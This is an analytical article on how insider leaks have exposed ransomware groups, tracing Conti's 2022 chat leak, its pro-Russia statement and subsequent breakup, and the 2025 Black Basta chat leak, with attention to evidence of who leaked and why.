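# Insider leaks and the breakup of criminal hacking groups

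## How criminal hacking groups are organised and how their secrets get out

An insider leak is the publication of a criminal hacking group's internal records by someone with inside access. The records are mostly chat logs, sometimes with member lists, source code or payment addresses. The leaker may be a defector (a member who has turned against the group) or an infiltrator, meaning an outsider, such as a researcher or police officer, who got in to watch or harm it. The best-known case is Conti, a Russian-speaking group. A Ukrainian security researcher published its chats in February 2022 in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) used them to reconstruct the group's business. Some exposed groups have fallen apart, some have carried on, and some were already failing. Whether groups that misuse AI would leak in the same way depends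 largely on how many people they need.

Most of the groups covered here make their money from ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. Most also steal data and threaten to publish it on a leak site, a web page where the group names victims who have not paid. An insider leak, by contrast, exposes the group's own secrets. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of cybercrime, counts more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025, many of them short-lived. Check Point Research, part of a security company, reported record levels of ransomware in the third quarter of 2026.

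### One payment and the hands it passes through

In 2023, three Americans who worked in the cybersecurity industry attacked several US organisations with ransomware called ALPHV BlackCat. BlackCat was ransomware-as-a-service, in which one team, the operators, supplies the ransomware and payment systems, and others, the affiliates, carry out attacks for a share of the ransom. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, the three affiliates agreed to give the operators 20% of whatever they collected. One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin. Under that agreement, about $240,000 went to the operators, and the affiliates split the remaining $960,000 three ways.

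In return for their cut, operators typically run the leak site, a chat page for negotiating, and a web portal where affiliates get a new copy of the ransomware for each victim, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency.

Many affiliates buy access to a victim's network from a seller, known in the trade as an "initial access broker". Aleksei Volkov, a Russian now serving an 81-month sentence, charged up to $1,000 for access to a business network plus a percentage of the profits, according to IT Pro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. CyberScoop puts the confirmed losses from the attacks he assisted at more than $9 million. The percentage matters more than the fee, since even 5% of a payment like the one to BlackCat would have been $60,000. A seller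 on such terms therefore has good reason to keep track of who paid what.

The two sides then negotiate the ransom. The affiliate usually bargains for the criminals, though large groups have had specialists. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) describes screenshots of one negotiation by The Gentlemen, a service that appeared in mid-2025, which began with a demand for $250,000 and ended with a payment of $190,000. Victims hire negotiators too, and Angelo Martino, one of the three BlackCat affiliates, worked as one. BlackCat paid him for information on clients' insurance limits and negotiating positions, according to MCAC's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*, a Maryland agency's copy of the prosecutors' statement. Investigators seized $10 million of assets from Martino, including a food truck and a luxury fishing boat, according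 to the US Department of Justice.

The money launderer comes last. Anyone can read the Bitcoin ledger, so a ransom is easy to follow until the launderer mixes the coins with other people's or converts them to another currency. Even then, the money can often be traced. Gray and colleagues followed known and likely ransom payments to Conti and its predecessor, Ryuk, and found that $17.9 million went to the exchange Huobi, $14.4 million to Ren Exchange and $12.6 million to Binance.

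Groups divide ransoms in quite different ways. The Gentlemen leaves its affiliates 90%, and Qilin, a dominant service of 2025, leaves them 80% to 85%. According to the NCSC, operators usually took about 45% until competition pushed their share down. Conti's arrangement is less clear. Of 32 payment addresses that Gray and colleagues examined, 17 showed an immediate split, most often with 20% going to the group. The NCSC, however, describes Conti as mainly an in-house business that paid its attackers a salary plus commission and kept most of the profit. Both accounts could be right if outside affiliates brought in only some of the victims. The difference matters for defection because a salaried worker and an affiliate who keeps 80% of a ransom have quite different things to lose.

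### Why there is a record to leak

People in these roles often know one another only by alias. Nine accounts were active in the leaked chats of The Gentlemen, and their users seem to have lived in time zones ranging from Moscow's to several hours further east. *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026), by a team of ransomware researchers at Ransom-ISAC, infers this from when they posted and their remarks about the time. People who work this way need a place they can join with only an alias, where they can hand over work, argue about shares and ask for wages.

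Conti ran its own server for Jabber, an open-source messaging system. Its leaked logs hold 168,624 messages from 463 users over twenty months, and logs from a second server, which ran Rocket.Chat, hold another 88,110 messages. A manager known as mango used the Jabber server to report to the leader, stern, on a team of about 80 people with a monthly payroll of $146,294. Workers also asked for their pay there and pasted in a Bitcoin address each time, so Gray and colleagues were able to find 665 addresses in the logs. Some recruits did not know what their employer did and asked in the chat why it paid in cryptocurrency.

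A business of this kind cannot easily do without the log. Affiliates of The Gentlemen often worked together on one victim and divided the 90% among themselves, so they needed an agreed record of who did what. In February 2026 the group's main operator, zeta88, wrote that if "rats" got in again the group would expel them and change its address on Tor, the anonymity network, but "the DB [database] stays". On 30 April zeta88 announced a plan to delete the chat server. Four days later zeta88 acknowledged on a criminal forum that part of it had leaked.

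Europol distinguishes public affiliate programmes, which take almost anyone, from semi-closed groups, which recruit selectively, and closed groups, whose members have probably worked together for years. Closed groups host much of their own infrastructure and buy fewer criminal services, so they appear less often in seized or leaked data. Any collection of leaks will therefore over-represent groups that recruit widely, and a breakup rate drawn from it may not hold for small, tight teams. Groups can also change type. According to Microsoft, The Gentlemen began as a closed group, opened to affiliates in September 2025 and later recruited through BreachForums, a criminal forum.

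### How the record gets out

A defector copies what the group has already shown its members. In August 2021 a disgruntled Conti affiliate known as m1Geelka posted the group's training materials and the addresses of some of its servers on XSS, a Russian-language forum. Conti was still advertising for recruits that November.

An infiltrator may publish the same files, but that leak shows that the group let a stranger in, not whether its members are loyal.

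Rivals also attack each other. Europol records a dispute between two services, DragonForce and RansomHub, in which a leak site went down in March 2025 and apparently stayed down for the rest of the year. That was sabotage, but an intruder who can take a rival's site offline may also be able to copy its contents.

A group can also lose its records through a supplier. On 2 May 2026 the hosting company 4VPS disclosed a breach of its website and billing system, and The Gentlemen blamed that breach for the loss of its chats. 4VPS says client data stayed intact.

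Finally, police seize servers. The FBI took over several BlackCat websites in December 2023, and in November 2025 Swiss and German police confiscated more than 12 terabytes of data from Cryptomixer, a laundering service. Material that police seize may become public years later in an indictment, or it may never become public.

Strictly speaking, only the defector and the infiltrator produce an insider leak. Other leaks are easily confused with these because the public sees an archive of chats on a website in every case. The equivalent for criminal forums is the database dump, a published copy of the forum's usernames, email addresses, IP addresses and private messages. Anyone who holds such records can then use them for doxxing, which means publishing the real identity of someone who acts under an alias.

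### Why people leak, and why it is hard to know

A leak is ideological if its stated or well-supported motive is a political, national or moral cause. A war can give many members such a motive, which makes it a common shock, a single event that gives many people a reason to defect at the same time. Other leakers have a personal grievance, often over pay. Some want to sell what they have, and some want to damage a competitor.

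Money is an awkward motive to classify, because a greedy member usually has better options than leaking. Disloyalty is presumably much more common than leaks. In October 2026, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* that Azazel, an affiliate of The Gentlemen, had run a parallel leak site while extorting about two dozen victims. Woollacott (2026) explains in *No honor amongst thieves, as hacker betrays his own gang* that Azazel did not pay the operator its share. Azazel published none of the group's records, and betrayed the group even though its service already let affiliates keep 90%.

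Outsiders can establish little about who leaked The Gentlemen's data, or why. On 5 May 2026 someone offered the data on a criminal forum for $10,000, then released it for free three days later. Perhaps no buyer came, or perhaps the seller never meant to sell it. The seller's forum account was new and had no reputation. Ransom-ISAC noticed that the seller's address on Tox, an encrypted messenger, differed from the one in the group's ransom notes, and took this to suggest that the seller was either not a current member or a member using a separate identity. The address also matches none of the eight that Check Point Research extracted from the group's ransomware. These mismatches are weak evidence either way, since a member who meant to betray the group would be unlikely to use a known address.

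The group's account is no more reliable. Its operator blamed the hosting company and described an attacker who had spent a month trying to extract data from outside. That may be true, but an operator would also want affiliates to believe it, because a careless supplier is less alarming than a traitor among them. Leakers can also misrepresent themselves. A thief can claim to have acted on principle, an infiltrator can pose as a disillusioned member to hide how the group was really breached, and a member can pose as an outside hacker to avoid being killed.

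### What counts as evidence

An account of any leak should first establish whether the records are genuine, then answer separately who leaked them, why, and whether the leak caused what followed. There is good evidence that the Conti records are genuine. Gaps in the logs coincide with times when police disrupted the group, the Bitcoin addresses are consistent with those already known from Conti and Ryuk, and Gray and colleagues found no internal contradictions.

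A genuine archive can still contain many false statements. In early October 2026, an unidentified source who gave no motive posted thousands of messages from the Silent Ransom Group, a Russia-based gang that extorts law firms. Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*, describes outside support for parts of the archive. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, linked addresses in it to known extortions, and the FBI had already warned that the gang sent impostors into victims' offices. But the roughly $200 million in settlements is the gang's own unconfirmed figure, and Martin found no proof that the gang tried the most violent schemes in the chats.

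The leaked data that researchers study can also be incomplete. Check Point Research had about 44 megabytes of The Gentlemen's data, while a screenshot from the seller showed about 16 gigabytes. Check Point also describes conversations from channels that Ransom-ISAC lists as missing from its own copy, so the two teams probably had different sets of files.

An alias and a confession should count for little in identifying a leaker. A court record counts for much more, as does proof that the person held an account from which the files could have come. The leaker's conduct is better evidence of motive than their stated reasons. It helps to know whether they first asked for money, whether the timing fits the cause they profess, and what they stood to lose. Where none of this evidence is available, a report should list the identity or motive as "unknown".

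Accounts of leaks most often go wrong about causation. A group's collapse can be attributed to a leak only if the leak explains it better than other explanations do. There is a serious alternative explanation for Conti's collapse. According to the NCSC, its leader appears to have left about a month before the leak with most of the money for wages, and the remaining members announced a temporary disbanding for lack of funds. Groups also collapse without a leak. The DarkSide brand collapsed after police seized the cryptocurrency of the affiliate behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company.

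### Breakup, rebrand and decline

A group breaks up when it stops working as an organisation and its members scatter. If largely the same people return under a new name, the group has rebranded rather than broken up. The security company Group-IB describes one such case, in which Hunters International became World Leaks. The NCSC considers rebranding so easy that leaked ransomware code seldom does lasting harm to the people who wrote it.

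Showing that two groups are connected takes evidence about people and money. Gray and colleagues linked Ryuk to Conti because known Ryuk cryptocurrency addresses had sent funds to addresses in the Conti logs. Shared code is much weaker evidence because anyone can reuse code once it is public. DragonForce, for example, builds its ransomware partly from leaked Conti and LockBit code.

Decline means that a group carries on with fewer attacks, members or earnings. In May 2025, a breach exposed negotiation messages and other internal data from LockBit, once among the largest services. Its victim count then fell sharply, although it still released a new version that September. The breach may have contributed to the decline, but police had already taken the service down in 2024 and it had struggled to recover. Victim counts are also a rough measure, because leak sites do not normally list victims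 who pay. A lower count can therefore mean fewer attacks or more payments.

It can also be too early to tell whether a group has broken up. Black Basta's chats leaked in 2025 and its leak sites are inactive, but Europol expects the people behind it to continue under a different brand. Whether the group broke up or rebranded depends on how many of them stayed together.

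## Conti: support for Russia, the leak and the breakup

Conti's size is hard to determine, even from its chats. On 29 June 2021 mango, the manager who reported to the group's leader, stern, listed 81 people on the payroll. Mango counted 62 on 18 July and 87 on 30 July, according to Krebs on Security (2022), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs. Some of the change was real, because Conti several times fired many employees at once after breaches of its own security. Mango may also have counted different sets of people on different days. README's *Inside the Conti leaks rattling the cybercrime underground* takes the 62 to be one team out of five or six. Krebs on Security's *Conti Ransomware Group Diaries, Part I* (2022) gives more than 100 salaried employees for the whole group, which seems a reasonable minimum and does not include affiliates.

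Conti's workers had plenty of grievances before the war that had nothing to do with politics. Most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, in Bitcoin, on the 1st and the 15th. Secureworks' *GOLD ULRICK Leaks Reveal Organizational Structure and Relationships* (GOLD ULRICK is the security company's name for Conti) puts the average at about $1,800, more than three times the average Russian salary. This was still poor pay for the trade. When Conti advertised jobs at $2,000, mango told stern, forum users replied that it was recruiting "galley slaves". Negotiators earned 0.5% to 1% of each ransom, according to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022). Coders who underperformed paid fines, which funded an employee-of-the-month bonus worth half a salary. At the top of the group, Gray and colleagues found $1.2 million in addresses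 that a manager called tramp seems to have owned, and $470,000 in mango's. Turnover among junior staff was high, and rival groups openly approached some senior staff.

The group should have been able to afford its wages. Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million of confirmed and likely income against $31.2 million of expenses. Their income figure is probably far too low, since Chainalysis attributed at least $180 million to Conti for 2021 alone. Affiliates took much of that. But if Conti kept 20%, its most common share in the payments that Gray and colleagues examined, it would have had about $36 million from that year. Analysts at Rapid7, a security company, estimated its wages and expenses at about $6 million a year. (A much larger figure, in Rapid7's *Conti Ransomware Group Internal Chats Leaked Over Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), puts more than $2 billion in the group's main Bitcoin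 address. No traced payments come anywhere near it.)

Even so, Conti stopped paying wages. On 21 February 2022, a manager called frances told staff on the Rocket.Chat server that the boss had apparently decided to lie low because of outside attention. Frances said there was not enough money to pay everyone and that staff should take two or three months off. The Intercept (2022) reported this after its reporters read the last month of the server's logs. Given Conti's revenue, the problem was probably who held the money rather than how much there was. That fits the NCSC's account, in which the leader left with most of the wages. The notice came four days before Conti's statement about the war and six days before the leak, so neither can have caused it.

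### The statement and the first release

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. The next day Conti announced "full support of Russian government" on its leak site and threatened the critical infrastructure of anyone who attacked Russia, as The Record's *Conti ransomware gang chats leaked by pro-Ukraine member* (2022) reported. Within hours the group replaced the text with a version that condemned the war and denied an alliance with any government, but still threatened retaliation for American cyberattacks. Adam Darrah, a former US government intelligence analyst, told README that the leaders had either realised or been told that the first version made them combatants, whom the US military could lawfully target. Conti's boss was apparently in hiding, so it is not clear who approved either version.

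LockBit, a rival service, declared itself neutral. "For us it is just business and we are all apolitical," it wrote on 27 February, in a message that it translated into eight languages. LockBit had both Russians and Ukrainians among its affiliates, so it had little to gain from taking sides. Analysts at the security company Flashpoint saw LockBit affiliates trying to recruit Conti's people, with neutrality as a selling point. BlackCat's operators condemned Conti's pledge and wrote that the internet was no place for politics.

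Early reports may overstate how far Conti itself split along national lines. Rapid7 wrote that a number of members sided with Ukraine, causing strife. Conti certainly used Ukrainians. Ukrainian police say a man from Kyiv disguised its malware for pay, according to the Odessa Journal. But the quarrel The Intercept found in Rocket.Chat was mostly over doubts about the war, rather than a revolt by Ukrainian members. A user called patrick, apparently a Russian citizen living in Australia, repeated the Kremlin's case for the invasion. Others asked what the point was, and one, biggie, said that people would die and nothing else would come of it. The channel had 160 users, but only a handful posted that month, so it is a poor guide to what the rest thought.

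In January a member called kermit had joked in the same channel about sending the group's correspondence to Krebs. On 27 February someone emailed journalists and researchers a link to about a year of Jabber logs, and a new Twitter account, @ContiLeaks, posted the same material. ProPublica puts this first batch at 60,000 messages. On 28 February and 1 March the account added many more files, along with pro-Ukrainian messages. The full leak eventually included older chats, the Rocket.Chat logs, training documents and source code. Some of the Jabber messages dated from after the first release, so Conti's administrators still could not cut off the leaker's access after they had learned of the leak.

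### Who the leaker was

On the day of the first release, The Record described the leaker as a member of Conti, apparently Ukrainian, who had hacked the group's Jabber server. Rapid7 inferred from the amount of material that it came from a very senior member or from several disgruntled affiliates. Other reports soon contradicted these accounts. On 1 March, Krebs described the leaker as a Ukrainian security researcher. A day later, IAPP's *Russian intelligence-linked ransomware gang has chat logs leaked* (2022) summarised a report in The Verge that such a researcher had infiltrated the group. Vitali Kremez, head of the threat intelligence company AdvIntel, said that he knew the leaker's identity and that the leaker was a researcher, not a turncoat affiliate, but he did not explain how he knew.

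Better evidence came a few weeks later, when Lyngaas interviewed the leaker, identified by the pseudonym Danylo, for CNN in *'I can fight with a keyboard'*. Danylo said he had first got into the group's systems in 2016, had watched it quietly since then and had passed information to European police. Lyngaas confirmed that Danylo had access to the @ContiLeaks account and to a website used for sharing the files. This is good evidence that Danylo published them, but there is only his word for how and when he got in, and he declined to go into detail. The date is at least possible even though Conti did not exist in 2016, because Secureworks dates the TrickBot malware to late that year. TrickBot came from a closely linked group in which stern also seems to have been a leader.

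The size of the archive is equally consistent with a leak by a senior member, as Rapid7 inferred, and one by an infiltrator. The archive contains private conversations among hundreds of people, and an ordinary member would have seen only a few of them, so whoever copied it needed access to the server. Danylo was not the only outsider to gain such access. Check Point Research found that a former professional security tester had once hacked the Jabber server to speak to stern, and later got a job.

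The original story still appears in recent research. *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (Cornell, Roughan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the release to "an apparent insider" and to internal dissent. The paper is about the timing of the messages and offers no new evidence about who leaked them.

If a Ukrainian member leaked the chats, that person was an ideological defector in the full sense, who gave up a living from the group for their country. But by his own account, Danylo had been working against the group for about six years. When the war began, he went from informing the police privately to publishing the group's files. His motive was plainly political. A Russian airstrike had landed near a relative's house, the leak began two days after Conti's statement, and he gave the files away. Publishing them also risked the access he had kept for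 years. He said an FBI agent asked him to stop, and a US law enforcement official told Lyngaas that the release was "reckless".

The leak was ideological, but the leaker was not a defector. It shows that a political cause can move an infiltrator to publish, but it is very little evidence of whether such a cause can turn a member against the group. The war affected all the members, yet nobody has publicly identified any of the users in the Jabber logs as a leaker in February or March 2022. A member may still have leaked. In the same weeks, someone hostile to Russia published personal dossiers on more than a dozen people in these groups, and Secureworks could not establish who did it.

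### What the chats revealed about hospitals and the FSB

Conti had attacked hospitals while telling its staff that it did not. On 26 October 2020 a member called troy wrote about hitting American clinics that week and gave a figure of 428 hospitals. In May 2021 the group encrypted the systems of Ireland's Health Service Executive, which refused to pay a $20 million ransom and did not finish restoring everything until 21 September. Estimates of the cost range from 100 million euros to more than $600 million. A week after the attack, a manager called alter assured staff that none of them had been involved and that the group did not attack hospitals.

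Some managers took the rule seriously. In one exchange reshaev, a senior developer, told a hacker to leave a sports clinic alone because the group had decided not to touch healthcare at all. In another, reshaev asked stern whether he had approved an attack on a hospital by an affiliate called dollar. Stern replied that he did not usually approve attacks. Hours later dollar sent stern what looks like a calculation of a 20% share. Members who morally objected to attacking hospitals could evidently find support within the group, but this did not stop the attacks.

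The chats also named American companies that had never disclosed an attack, some of which had paid. But the few passages about Russian intelligence probably did Conti the most harm. On 9 April 2021 mango told a colleague, professor, that an associate called johnyboy77 had got into the email of someone at Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group. Johnyboy77 was downloading the files and had written "NAVALNI FSB". Mango asked whether they were patriots, and professor said of course they were. Bellingcat had investigated the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, in which agents of the FSB, Russia's security service, had been implicated.

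On their own, those two words may only describe what was in the files, since Bellingcat's work was about Navalny and the FSB, but Rapid7 read the conversation as a sign that the FSB funded part of Conti's work. The stronger evidence comes from outside the chats, from Christo Grozev of Bellingcat, who said that his organisation had earlier received an anonymous tip that a cybercrime group had hacked one of its contributors on the FSB's orders. In the chats, members also mentioned Liteyny Avenue in St Petersburg, where the FSB has offices, and one message described a Conti boss as being "in service of Pu". The Intercept concluded that Conti was an independent criminal business without formal ties to the state, though Russian intelligence had apparently approached its members at least once. That seems about right, but even an occasional favour for the FSB was a serious problem for a victim deciding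 whether it could lawfully pay.

### Recovery in March, shutdown in May

On 2 March an administrator called tort told mango that he had deleted the group's virtual servers, wiped the disks and shut the machines down. After three minutes without a reply, tort asked someone else whether they needed the backups. The group soon had new servers, and Rapid7 reported on 9 March that Conti had resumed normal operations. More than two dozen new victims appeared on the group's leak site between 1 and 9 March.

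The full count for March 2022 was higher still, at more than 70 new victims according to SecurityWeek, which made it the second-highest month since January 2021. Secureworks' *GOLD ULRICK Continues Conti Operations Despite Public Disclosures* reports an average of 43 new victims a month on the site in 2021, with a peak of 95 that November. Secureworks concluded that the leak had not hampered the group. On 31 March, a member posting as Jordan Conti told a criminal forum that the leak had done little damage. He said that half of all victims paid and that the average payment was "700k", presumably in dollars.

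Conti sent its staff on unpaid leave in February, yet March was one of its busiest months. One reason may be that the leave mattered mainly to salaried staff, while affiliates and others who were paid a share of the ransoms carried on. Another is that the count on a leak site also rises when fewer victims pay. Suppose, taking Jordan Conti's 50% at face value, that Conti attacked 86 organisations in a typical month of 2021 and listed the 43 that refused to pay. If it also attacked 86 in March, its 70 listings would mean that fewer than one victim in five had paid. The March figure is good evidence that Conti could still break into networks, but not that its business was healthy.

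Jordan Conti's boast about ransom income is doubtful. A 50% payment rate and an average payment of $700,000 would give about $360 million for 2021, twice the Chainalysis figure. The Chainalysis figure is a minimum, but he also had reason to exaggerate to reassure affiliates.

The recovery did not last. Conti listed 11 victims in the first four days of April, close to the March pace, but Secureworks found that the rate fell over the following months. In mid-April the group attacked the government of Costa Rica and demanded $20 million, which the government did not pay. On 6 May AdvIntel said Conti was closing the brand. *DisCONTInued*, AdvIntel's account of the shutdown (Bogusalvskiy and Kremez, 2022), reports that the control panel for the leak site and the negotiation site went offline on 19 May while the group reset its chatrooms and servers. The public blog stayed up a little longer, and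 on 20 May the group was using it to call the United States "a cancer on the body of the earth". The sites went offline in June.

TechTarget's *AdvIntel* reports that AdvIntel's researchers believed Conti attacked Costa Rica largely to appear active while its members moved elsewhere. AdvIntel may have heard this from its sources, but Conti seems to have wanted the money too. One of its last posts appeared to blame the United States for preventing Costa Rica from paying.

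### Where the members went

AdvIntel also gave the fullest description of what came next. According to SecurityWeek's *Conti Ransomware Operation Shut Down After Brand Becomes Toxic*, it described a looser network that had replaced the old hierarchy. Karakurt, Black Basta and BlackByte belonged to the network as fully autonomous groups. Other Conti people worked inside existing services, including BlackCat, Hive, HelloKitty and AvosLocker, and used their ransomware. Some worked alone. Tech Newsday's *Conti ransomware brand is dead, but gang restructures* explains that Conti's leaders also took over small groups outright and kept the groups' names. The leader of a small group lost independence but gained a great deal of manpower. AdvIntel believed that personal loyalty, especially to reshaev, held the network together.

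Payment data supports some of this. Chainalysis found former Conti affiliates working with Suncrypt, Hive, Monti and LockBit, according to The Record, and linked stern to Quantum, Karakurt, Diavol and Royal. Hive and Karakurt are the best-supported names on the list because they appear in both companies' accounts. On 31 May, Hive attacked Costa Rica's national health service, weeks after Conti had attacked the government. Experts quoted in Krebs on Security's *Costa Rica May Be Pawn in Conti Ransomware Group's Bid to Rebrand* (2022) saw good reason to think that the same people were behind both attacks. The link to BlackCat is more surprising because its operators had publicly condemned Conti's pledge in February, but they could still have wanted Conti's hackers.

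The claim of lasting loyalty is harder to accept, because LockBit is on the Chainalysis list, and affiliates who join Conti's main competitor are working for a different group. Other evidence is compatible with continued control by Conti's leaders. Allan Liska, a ransomware specialist at the security company Recorded Future, confirmed in The Record's *Notorious cybercrime gang Conti 'shuts down'* that Conti had taken down much of its infrastructure. He doubted Conti's claim that the pieces would be independent of one another, because that would mean less money for the leaders. His doubt is compatible with AdvIntel's account of a network that still answered to its old leaders.

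Conti, an organisation with a payroll, departments and offices, ceased to exist, and its members scattered among at least half a dozen groups. Some teams stayed together under new names, so for them the breakup was closer to a rebrand. Very few members seem to have left crime because of the leak.

### What ended Conti

The main evidence that the leak caused Conti's breakup is timing. Conti closed within three months of the leak, after it had to rebuild its servers and its source code had become public. AdvIntel also said that the group's ransomware had become "highly detectable", which the publication of its code may have made worse. But Conti had recovered from similar setbacks before. It rebuilt after US Cyber Command destroyed its infrastructure in autumn 2020, and it survived the publication of its training manual in 2021. In 2022 it was attacking new victims within about ten days of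 the leak. If exposure alone had ended the group, it should have been short of victims in March, but it was not.

Conti seems to have lacked victims willing to pay. Americans cannot legally pay anyone on the US Treasury's sanctions list. Conti was never on the list by name, but the FSB was, and a payment to a group working for the FSB could be a payment to the FSB. Lawyers and negotiators told ProPublica that most victims had not paid after Conti's statement, partly for this reason and partly because it looked bad to pay a group linked to Russia. Coveware, a negotiating firm whose decisions insurers relied on heavily, stopped paying Conti but kept talking to it on victims' behalf. Chainalysis also found that the group's FSB ties made victims and the firms advising them wary of paying.

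AdvIntel's stronger claim, that Conti had received no ransoms since February, is wrong. Cypfer, a Canadian intermediary, told ProPublica that it had paid Conti on behalf of about a dozen victims after the war began, more than a third of them American. Its chief executive, Daniel Tobok, said that some companies would otherwise have had to lay off staff or close. Cypfer did not disclose the amounts, but a dozen payments at the average Jordan Conti claimed would total more than $8 million.

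Nobody has published monthly figures for Conti's income in the spring of 2022, so we don't know how far it fell. Gray and colleagues worked from addresses in the leaked chats, which end when the leak does. Total ransomware revenue also fell by about $300 million in 2022, according to Chainalysis, so Conti would probably have lost some income anyway. The evidence that victims stopped paying is mostly testimony from people who arranged payments. They were well placed to know, and their testimony is stronger because Coveware, which stopped arranging payments, describes the same pressure as Cypfer, which continued.

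It is much harder to say how much of that pressure came from the statement and how much from the leak, because they were only two days apart. The negotiators date the change from the statement, which was enough on its own to tie Conti to the Russian government in the public mind. But a declaration of support is not evidence of working for an intelligence service. A cautious lawyer would have looked for that evidence in the chats about Bellingcat and the FSB, which were public only because of Danylo. The leak may well have done more damage by making payment look illegal than by exposing servers and code. Many people took LockBit for a Russian group too, and Conti's affiliates still thought it worth joining, which suggests that being Russian was not enough to deter victims from paying. But LockBit had not pledged support for Moscow or had its chats leaked, so the comparison cannot separate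 the effects of the statement and the leak.

The remaining explanation is that Conti was going to reorganise anyway. AdvIntel called the shutdown "a calculated move", and several news reports repeated this. These reports all draw on the same AdvIntel research, which relied on sources that nobody else can check, so they count as one piece of evidence. AdvIntel's dates also suggest that the plan did not predate the war. It saw the first signs of the shutdown in late April, according to Computer Weekly's *Did the Conti ransomware crew orchestrate its own demise*, and it put the start of the new subdivisions about two months before the closure, in the second half of March. Both dates fall after the statement and the leak. AdvIntel itself blamed the loss of ransom income, so Conti seems to have been calculating how to retire a brand that could no longer collect ransoms.

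The evidence of trouble before the war is stronger than the evidence of a plan. Cornell and colleagues found that activity on the leaked server fell after an instruction in October 2021 to move to a new address, but people who moved would have disappeared from the record without leaving Conti. The notice of 21 February is much stronger evidence, because a missing leader and missing wages are serious for any business, especially one whose staff had low pay and offers from competitors. Yet frances asked people to take two to three months' leave, which suggests that the remaining managers expected to start again. That leave would have ended between late April and late May, just as Conti was closing.

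Most likely, Conti was already short of leadership and cash when its statement supporting Russia and the leaked FSB chats together scared victims out of paying ransoms that might have rescued it. The loss of payments is the best-supported immediate cause of the breakup. It is less clear whether the wage crisis alone would have ended the group, or whether Conti could have survived the leak if it had kept quiet about the war, as LockBit did. Its record of recoveries suggests that it might have survived.

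## Black Basta: a leak from a group already in decline

Black Basta appeared in April 2022, as Conti was shutting down, and its leader was probably a former Conti manager known as tramp. *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal the gang's operations* (Paganini, 2025) cites research by Elliptic and Corvus Insurance that traced at least $107 million in ransoms from more than 90 victims to the group by late 2023.

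On 11 February 2025, someone using the name ExploitWhispers uploaded Black Basta's internal chats to MEGA, a file-sharing site, and later to a Telegram channel called "Basta Whisper". *Black Basta exposed*, by the threat intelligence company Intel 471, counts 197,000 messages from 80 chatrooms, dated from 18 September 2023 to 28 September 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *Black Basta Leak Offers Glimpse Into Group’s Inner Workings*, few people noticed the leak until 20 February, when PRODAFT, another threat intelligence company, posted about it. PRODAFT added that the group had been mostly inactive since the start of the year. The chats end three months before that, so they can show the group's problems in 2024 but not how it stopped working.

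The records seem to be genuine. Computer Weekly found that the leader, who used the account gg, posted nothing from 21 June to 2 July 2024. An Armenian news site had reported the arrest of a Russian called Oleg Nefedov on 21 June. The security company Kela also matched a login in the chats to one in its collection of stolen passwords.

### The claim about Russian banks

ExploitWhispers wrote that Black Basta had crossed a line by hacking "domestic banks", meaning Russian ones. Russian-speaking criminals have an informal rule against attacking targets in Russia, because the Russian state tolerates them only while they cause no trouble there.

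Nobody has confirmed or ruled out the attacks. Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* reports no sign in the messages that the group targeted Russian banks, and the company knew of no such attack in the preceding months. Intel 471 could not verify the claim either. But the leaker described the attacks as recent, and an attack in the winter of 2024–25 would have come too late to appear in the chats. A Russian bank would also have little reason to tell an American security company about a breach.

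Black Basta had risked trouble with the Russian authorities before. In October 2023 it went ahead with an attack on a South Korean maker of car parts even though many of the compromised systems seem to have belonged to the firm's Russian office, according to *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked* in Communications of the ACM. The article also reports 533 Russian IP addresses in the chats, against 1,866 American ones. This is weak evidence of attacks on Russia, since an address in a chat may belong to a rented server as easily as to a victim. In March 2024 tinker, a negotiator who claimed to have rewritten Conti's pro-Russian statement as a call for peace, warned gg that the FSB was looking for him over an attack on "friendly countries". Gg replied that the group sometimes probed China but never encrypted anything there.

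The only evidence that the leak was ideological is the leaker's own word, though CPO Magazine called the alleged attacks on Russian banks the likely motive. Even if Black Basta did attack the banks, a member could have objected out of self-interest, because such an attack would endanger every criminal who depends on Russian tolerance. The accusation would also have suited anyone who wanted to hurt gg, who boasted of protection from senior officials, since robbing Russian banks is one of the few things that might have lost him that protection. A rival or a Western police force would have had as much reason to make the claim as an angry Russian.

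### Who could have copied the chats

ExploitWhispers was a new name. The leaker used feminine forms in Russian, so she may have been a woman, or someone may have wanted readers to think so. Besides complaining about the banks, the leaker said that the leader put his own profits ahead of the group's unity, which sounds more like a disgruntled member than a patriot. Keegan Keplinger, a researcher at the security company SpyCloud, thought the vengeful tone suggested someone who was already inside the chat. But an outsider who had read a year of the group's messages would have known about its quarrels and could have copied the tone.

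The contents of the archive are better evidence of the leak's source than the leaker's style. In 2024 gg ordered a new ransomware program from a developer called mecor and insisted that only the two of them should know about it. The leak includes their discussion and a private conversation in which gg told chuck, another associate, how he had escaped after his arrest. An ordinary affiliate could not have seen both. The leaker, or whoever supplied the leaker, probably had access to the chat server or to gg's own account. An administrator with a grudge, a hacker or a police force could have had that access.

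The date of the last message is another clue. Gg decided to move the group to a new chat server in September 2024, according to ChannelE2E's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak*, which carries an analysis by the security company Flare. If the leaker lost access in that move, they were probably not a trusted member by February 2025. But a current member could have held back the newer messages to avoid narrowing the list of suspects. The gap between the last message and the leak also makes the story about the banks less plausible, though it does not rule it out, since Danylo had watched Conti's circle for years before the invasion prompted him to publish.

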